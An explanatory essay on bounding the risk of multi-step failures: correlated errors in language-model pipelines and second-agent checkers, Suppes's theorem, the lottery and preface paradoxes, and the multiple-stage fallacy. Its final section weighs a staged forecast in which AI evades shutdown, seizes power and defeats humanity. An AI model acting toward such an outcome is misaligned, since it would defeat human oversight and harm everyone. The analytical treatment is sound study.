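Li tested a pipeline that classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of an attack. As in Li's three-step example, a step fails if its list of possible answers omits the right one. Li allowed each step a 5% chance of failure, so the union bound for the pipeline was 10%. The tests combined six language models with two datasets, and the pipeline failed on 7.3% of cases on average.

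Li then used samples with known answers to compare two ways of getting a smaller upper limit on risk than the sum. The direct audit counts the cases in which either step fails. Its upper limit averaged 0.086, which is 13.7% below the sum. The modular method uses separate limits for the two steps and for their joint failures. Its upper limits for the steps added up to 0.106, and subtracting a lower limit of 0.007 for joint failures left 0.099. This was only 0.6% below the original sum, because the margins for error in the three estimates offset most of the benefit.

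The direct audit was worth doing only when it was large. With 397 cases per model from one dataset and 109 from the other, it gave an average limit of 0.124, which is worse than the sum. The limit of 0.086 required 3,500 and 1,376 cases. Even then, only seven of the 12 combinations had a limit below 0.10. If the joint failure probability is 0.001, an auditor needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one joint failure.

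None of these limits applies if the traffic changes. Li took first-step classifiers calibrated on one dataset and ran them on the other. In all 12 tests, the lists omitted the right answer for every one of 2,000 cases, even though two of the models ranked the right answer first more than 75% of the time. The models were less confident on unfamiliar traffic, so almost all the lists were empty. Accounting for dependence cannot correct an estimate that uses a failure probability of 0.05 for a step when that probability has risen to 1.

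### Correlation created by the labels

In an earlier version of the experiment, Li found a correlation of 0.78 between the failures of the two steps, which turned out to be caused by the labels. The second step was supposed to name the attack technique, but each traffic category had exactly one technique assigned to it. In all 20,958 cases that Li checked, the second label was another name for the first, so a model that got the category wrong would almost inevitably get the technique wrong too.

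The same thing happens to a lesser degree when one label is a broader version of the other. Suppose one step identifies an attack tool and another identifies the tool's category. If every list of tools is consistent with the list of categories, the tool step fails whenever the category step does. With failure probabilities of 0.05 for the tool and 0.04 for the category, the correlation is 0.89, regardless of what the model has learned. The pipeline's failure probability is 0.05, but adding the two probabilities gives 0.09 because it counts most failures twice.

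Li replaced the second task with one that required a separate decision: choosing between four variants of the same kind of attack. The average correlation fell to 0.30. The correlation was close to zero in the dataset of denial-of-service attacks and between 0.15 and 0.78 in the dataset of network probes, depending on the model. Before measuring dependence, an analyst should therefore check that a supposed second step can fail separately from the first.

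### Shared models or shared difficulty

To find out why the remaining failures coincided, Li paired the first step of one model with the second step of another on the same traffic. In the probe dataset, the correlation between failures at the two steps was 0.513 with the same model and 0.509 with different ones, which suggests that the failures didn't come from something particular to each model. The correlation fell to 0.006 when Li shuffled the cases so that the two steps no longer dealt with the same traffic. Li concludes that some cases are hard for every model at both steps.

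Bhardwaj and colleagues, by contrast, emphasise the shared model. Shared difficulty could still explain much of the correlation in their data, because agents with different models also failed together far more often than independence implies. Where individual failure rates were similar, the covariance of the failures was 0.216 with the same model and 0.191 with a different vendor's model, so changing the model removed only about 12% of it.

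An effect of that size would be compatible with Li's results. In the probe dataset, the covariance was 0.018 with the same model, and Li's 95% interval for the part due to sharing a model runs from −0.006 to 0.005. The upper end is more than a quarter of that covariance, so the two studies differ more in emphasis than in their numbers.

Differences in the tasks could also matter. In the two smaller experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the agents received the same mission and ran with settings that allowed little randomness, so two copies of a model could easily repeat the same mistake. Li's two steps answered different questions, and Li had fine-tuned the model separately for each step.

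Neither experiment isolates the cause completely. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the model's skill along with its identity, and they say a better test would use two different models with equal failure rates. They also used mid-sized models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the most capable ones. Li's test of shared difficulty depends mainly on one dataset, since the other had almost no correlation to explain.

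If every step in a pipeline must succeed, a developer can measure the risk by auditing the whole pipeline, whatever makes the failures dependent. The cause matters more to a developer who wants a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes. In the handoff experiment, when both agents ran the same model, the second failed on 92% of the missions that the first had failed. When the second ran a different vendor's model, it still failed on 87%. A checker that works from the original task instead of the first agent's output might do better, but if the hard cases are hard for every model, changing the model will prevent only some of the joint failures.

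## Arguments with many uncertain premises

A valid argument with several premises resembles a series system. Its conclusion must be true if all the premises are, but a single false premise removes that guarantee. In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Suppes (1966) showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, where a statement's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. The philosopher Ernest Adams later built a logic of uncertain statements on this result.

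The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore at most the probability that at least one premise is false. By the union bound, this is at most the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false.

If ten premises each have a probability of 0.99, their uncertainties add up to 0.10, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90. If the premises are also independent, they are all true with probability 0.904, which raises the lower bound by less than half a percentage point. The gap between the two bounds is largest at 100 premises, where the bound that doesn't assume independence reaches zero.

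| Premises, each with probability 0.99 | Guaranteed probability of the conclusion | Probability that all are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.904 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.605 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.366 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.134 |

Suppes proved that the individual probabilities can't give a better guarantee. In his worst case, no two premises are ever false together, and the conclusion is false whenever any premise is. He thought the theorem matched a common-sense suspicion of elaborate arguments about politics or people's motives, even ones whose logic looks flawless. Textbook arguments usually have only two to four premises. Adams and Levine note in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that such arguments are unlikely to lead from very probable premises to a very improbable conclusion.

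### A false premise doesn't make the conclusion false

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) describes a student who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give the week's logic lecture. On his way to the lecture, he meets Bright hurrying in the opposite direction, concludes that Dullard will be lecturing, and goes to the pub. If the notice and Bright's absence are each 99% certain, the probability that Dullard will lecture is at least 98%.

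Here 0.98 is also the exact probability, provided the two men never lecture together. If Dullard doesn't lecture, either Bright does or nobody does, and in each case exactly one premise is false.

Most arguments aren't like this. Suppose someone argues that a shop is shut because today is Sunday and the shop shuts on Sundays. If today is really Monday, the shop may still be shut for a holiday. In general,

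P(conclusion) = P(all premises true) + P(some premise false) × P(conclusion, given that some premise is false).

If ten independent premises each have probability 0.99, and the conclusion is true in half the cases where at least one premise is false, the conclusion has probability 0.904 + 0.096 × 0.5 = 0.952. Without the assumption about those cases, its probability could be anywhere from 0.904 to 1. An argument whose 200 premises are all true with probability only 0.134 gives its conclusion little support, but the conclusion could still be almost certain for other reasons.

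The theorem also requires the argument to be valid, and an unstated premise is easy to miss. In Edgington's example, someone thinks it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. The probability that Mary gets a higher mark than Sue must then be at least 70%. If the three are playing tennis instead, the same two probabilities don't constrain the probability that Mary beats Sue, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue without Mary beating Sue.

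### Arguments with spare premises

Some arguments can survive a false premise. Suppose a picnic needs fine weather, which has a probability of 0.9, and food from at least one of two friends, each of whom will bring some with probability 0.8. The planner also assumes that the park café will be open, which has a probability of 0.6. The probabilities that these four premises are false add up to 0.9, but the picnic doesn't depend on the café, and leaving it out lowers the union bound to 0.5.

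Adams and Levine lower the bound further by giving each premise a weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) defines the weight as 1 divided by the size of the smallest group of premises that includes the premise and that the argument can't do without. The weather has weight 1, because the argument fails without it. Each friend has weight 1/2, because the argument fails only if both are removed, and the café has weight 0. The picnic's uncertainty is then at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3.

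This allows useful conclusions from very many premises. In one of Adams and Levine's examples, a telephone survey records 1,000 people as Democrats, and each record is wrong with probability 0.02. The expected number of errors is 20, so the probability that every record is right could be zero. But the claim that more than 900 of the people are Democrats is false only if at least 100 records are wrong. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most 20/100 = 0.2. If the errors are independent, it is below 10^−36.

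A difference this large means that people's confidence in the survey comes mostly from assuming independence and only partly from logic. Adams and Levine call some inferences "deceptively deductive" for this reason. Suppose an expert compares ten handwriting samples in all 45 pairs, finds the same writer every time, and is wrong about each pair with probability 0.1. It follows logically that one person wrote all ten, but this conclusion is guaranteed a probability of only 0.5. If the errors are independent, and every way of dividing the samples among writers was equally likely beforehand, the conclusion's uncertainty would be about 0.02 even with an expert who is right only two thirds of the time.

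### The lottery and the preface

The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox in 1959. A fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner, so each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. If that probability justifies believing that one ticket will lose, it justifies the same belief about every other ticket. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

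The lottery is an example of Suppes's worst case. Only one ticket can win, so no two of the million statements can both be false. Their uncertainties add up to 1, and the probability that they are all true is 0. Assuming independence would give a probability of 0.37 that nobody wins.

Makinson (1965) describes a similar problem in *The Paradox of the Preface*. An author believes every claim in a new book, but has found mistakes in earlier books and says in the preface that this one must contain some too. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they can't all be true.

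If the book makes 200 claims, each with probability 0.99, the uncertainties add up to 2, so the bound doesn't limit the probability that the book contains an error. If the claims are independent, the book is free of errors with probability 0.134. An author who believes only what is at least 99% probable wouldn't yet believe that the book contains an error, and would believe it only if the book made at least 459 such claims. If one unreliable source could have made many claims false at once, the book is more likely to be free of errors, with a probability of up to 0.99.

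The author's confidence in each claim therefore isn't enough to determine whether the preface is right. Experience with earlier books is better evidence because it concerns whole books. Similarly, engineers can estimate a machine's failure rate by testing the assembled machine, without assuming anything about how its parts interact.

### Responses to the paradoxes

Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, describes the lottery paradox as a conflict between three principles. The first, the Lockean thesis, is that it is rational to believe anything more probable than some threshold below 1. The second is that if someone rationally believes each of two statements, it is rational for them to believe that both are true. The third is that it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

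Kyburg rejected the conjunction principle, which says that if it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe all of them together. On his view, someone can rationally believe of each ticket in a lottery that it will lose without believing that they will all lose. This person's beliefs can't all be true, because one ticket must win, but none of them is a contradiction by itself.

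Makinson at first suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set isn't, and accepted that the author would then have to change something. Makinson (2012) considers the options in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*. Dropping the preface's admission of error would show too much confidence. Cutting doubtful claims would leave a very short book. If the claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.99, an author who wanted to be 90% sure of having made no mistake could keep only ten of the 200. Checking everything again is sensible until it takes too much effort. After that, Makinson thinks the author may keep the inconsistent beliefs, provided that no small group of them is inconsistent.

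He also keeps a limited form of the conjunction principle. Combining beliefs loses some probability, but never more than the sum of their uncertainties. If five beliefs each have probability 0.99, their conjunction has probability at least 0.95, which is good enough for many purposes.

If inconsistent beliefs can be rational, paradoxes seem harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* raises this objection, asking why philosophers should then revise their views when they find a few plausible statements that can't all be true. The entry suggests that Kyburg could answer that inconsistency matters more in a small set. The theorem makes this precise. If n statements can't all be true, their uncertainties add up to at least 1, so at least one has an uncertainty of 1/n or more. With four such statements, at least one has a probability of 0.75 or less, which is a good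 reason to look for the weak one. A million such statements can each have a probability of 0.999999.

A harder case for Kyburg is a logic student who has to pick 100 truths from a list that contains only logical truths and contradictions. The student believes each answer but expects at least one to be wrong. If an answer is wrong, the student believes a contradiction. If all of them are right, the belief that at least one is wrong contradicts a logical truth. Giving up the conjunction principle doesn't help, because in either case one of the student's beliefs is contradictory on its own. Suppes's theorem can't describe the student's doubts either, since probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1.

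Another response is to give up the Lockean thesis. Before the draw, people are reluctant to say flatly that a lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds, but they will say that it lost after reading the result in a newspaper that might contain a misprint. This suggests that high probability isn't enough for an outright claim. But Kyburg objected that if belief required certainty, we would have almost no beliefs about the world.

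Edgington prefers to work with degrees of belief. Two sailors may both believe that there will be no storm, but one takes a boat out because she is almost certain, while the other stays ashore because he thinks a storm is only slightly less likely than not. Saying that both "believe" it hides the difference in confidence that explains why they act differently. With degrees of belief, the paradoxes are cases in which many small uncertainties add up. This is the most useful answer for anyone who has to act on a long argument, although it leaves open when a person may state a conclusion without qualification.

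All three principles can also hold together in certain situations. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, prove exactly when they do, assuming that every possibility has a probability above zero. There must be a strongest belief, one that implies all the others, and each possibility it allows must be more probable than all the possibilities it rules out combined.

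Suppose tomorrow will be dry with probability 0.6, have light rain with probability 0.3 or bring a storm with probability 0.1, and the threshold for belief is 0.85. The strongest belief is that there will be no storm. Dry weather and light rain are each more likely than the storm it rules out, so the beliefs are consistent with one another. A fair lottery fails this test because all its outcomes are equally likely.

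However, the condition is easily broken. Someone who also thinks about two coin tosses splits light rain into four possibilities, each with a probability of 0.075, and the beliefs about the weather and the coins no longer fit together. "No storm" has a probability of 0.9 and "not both light rain and two heads" has a probability of 0.925, but the probability that both are true is only 0.825.

### Multiplying the probabilities of stages

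Forecasters often list the stages that must all happen before some event, give each a probability and multiply. Before the 2016 election, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a probability of about 50%, for a product of 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, used the forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

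One of his objections is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The product is exact, even if the stages are not independent, when each figure is the probability of passing a stage given that all the earlier ones were passed. But someone who has passed four hard stages has shown strength, so the later figures should be higher. According to the wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, a low forecast at the start may have been reasonable, and the likelier mistake was to imply that, even after passing four stages, Trump would have at most a 50% chance at each of the remaining two.

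Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong, and passes each stage with probability 0.9 if strong and 0.4 if weak. The average probability of passing any one stage is then 0.5.

| | Multiplying 0.5 for each stage | Strong or weak candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all six stages | 1.6% | 11% |
| Passes the last two, after passing four | 25% | 72% |

Prediction markets put Trump's chances at about 75% when two stages remained. The model shows that a 50% chance at each stage is compatible with a forecast seven times as high as Silver's opening one, but it doesn't prove that his was too low, since its figures are invented. The stages are positively dependent, like components that share an unknown failure rate.

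Yudkowsky also objects that people are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability. If ten stages each have a true probability of 0.98, they all happen with probability 0.82. A forecaster who never goes above 0.9 can get at most 0.35, and one who never goes above 0.8 can get at most 0.11. Adding stages lowers the result further, so someone who wants the event to look unlikely can list more of them. *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable, because they have learned to distrust figures like 90%.

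The third objection is that the event may also happen by other routes. The product covers only the route the forecaster listed, so it is a lower bound on the event's probability rather than an estimate of it.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advised against this style of reasoning altogether. His worst example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman agreed in his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, that people can misuse the method, but he defended breaking estimates into stages.

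### A dispute over five stages

The same disagreement came up over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and split the catastrophe into five stages.

| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|
| People build AI that could seize power | 0.9 |
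| Ordinary training fails to make it safe | 0.3 |
| Better safety methods also fail | 0.3 |
| People don't notice in time and shut it down | 0.4 |
| The AI is able to defeat humanity | 0.8 |

The product is 2.6%, which the reviewer still considered an alarmingly high risk. He knew of the multiple-stage fallacy and replied that ignoring stages is also a mistake, because people often find a detailed story convincing without noticing how many separate things it requires. He had also made each probability conditional on the earlier stages.

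Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that calling a probability conditional doesn't ensure that it has been adjusted enough for the earlier failures. For example, if ordinary training fails, that may indicate that making AI safe is hard in general. Raising the third figure from 0.3 to 0.6 for this reason would double the result to 5.2%. Even with the same arithmetic, the two writers can disagree about how much each failure should change the estimate for the next.

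Harms also applied the method to survival. To survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity has to survive it every year. A 99% chance of surviving any single year sounds cautious, but multiplying a hundred of them gives only a 37% chance of surviving the century. The method can make either outcome look unlikely, depending on whether a forecaster splits catastrophe into stages or survival into years. The forecaster can check for this by breaking down both outcomes separately. If the two results don't add up to about 1, at least one of the breakdowns is wrong.

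Harms listed several routes that the five stages omit, including people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe. The reviewer had put that risk at 8%. When it is combined with the 2.6%, the probability that at least one of the two happens is between 8% and 10.6%, whatever the dependence between them. Including this route therefore raises the total more than doubling any of the five figures would.

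Listing many routes to an event can also make it look too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who lists many routes, slightly overestimates the probability of each and adds them up will get a large total. If ten routes each have a true probability of 0.01, the probability that at least one occurs is at most 0.1, but estimating each at 0.05 gives a total of 0.5.
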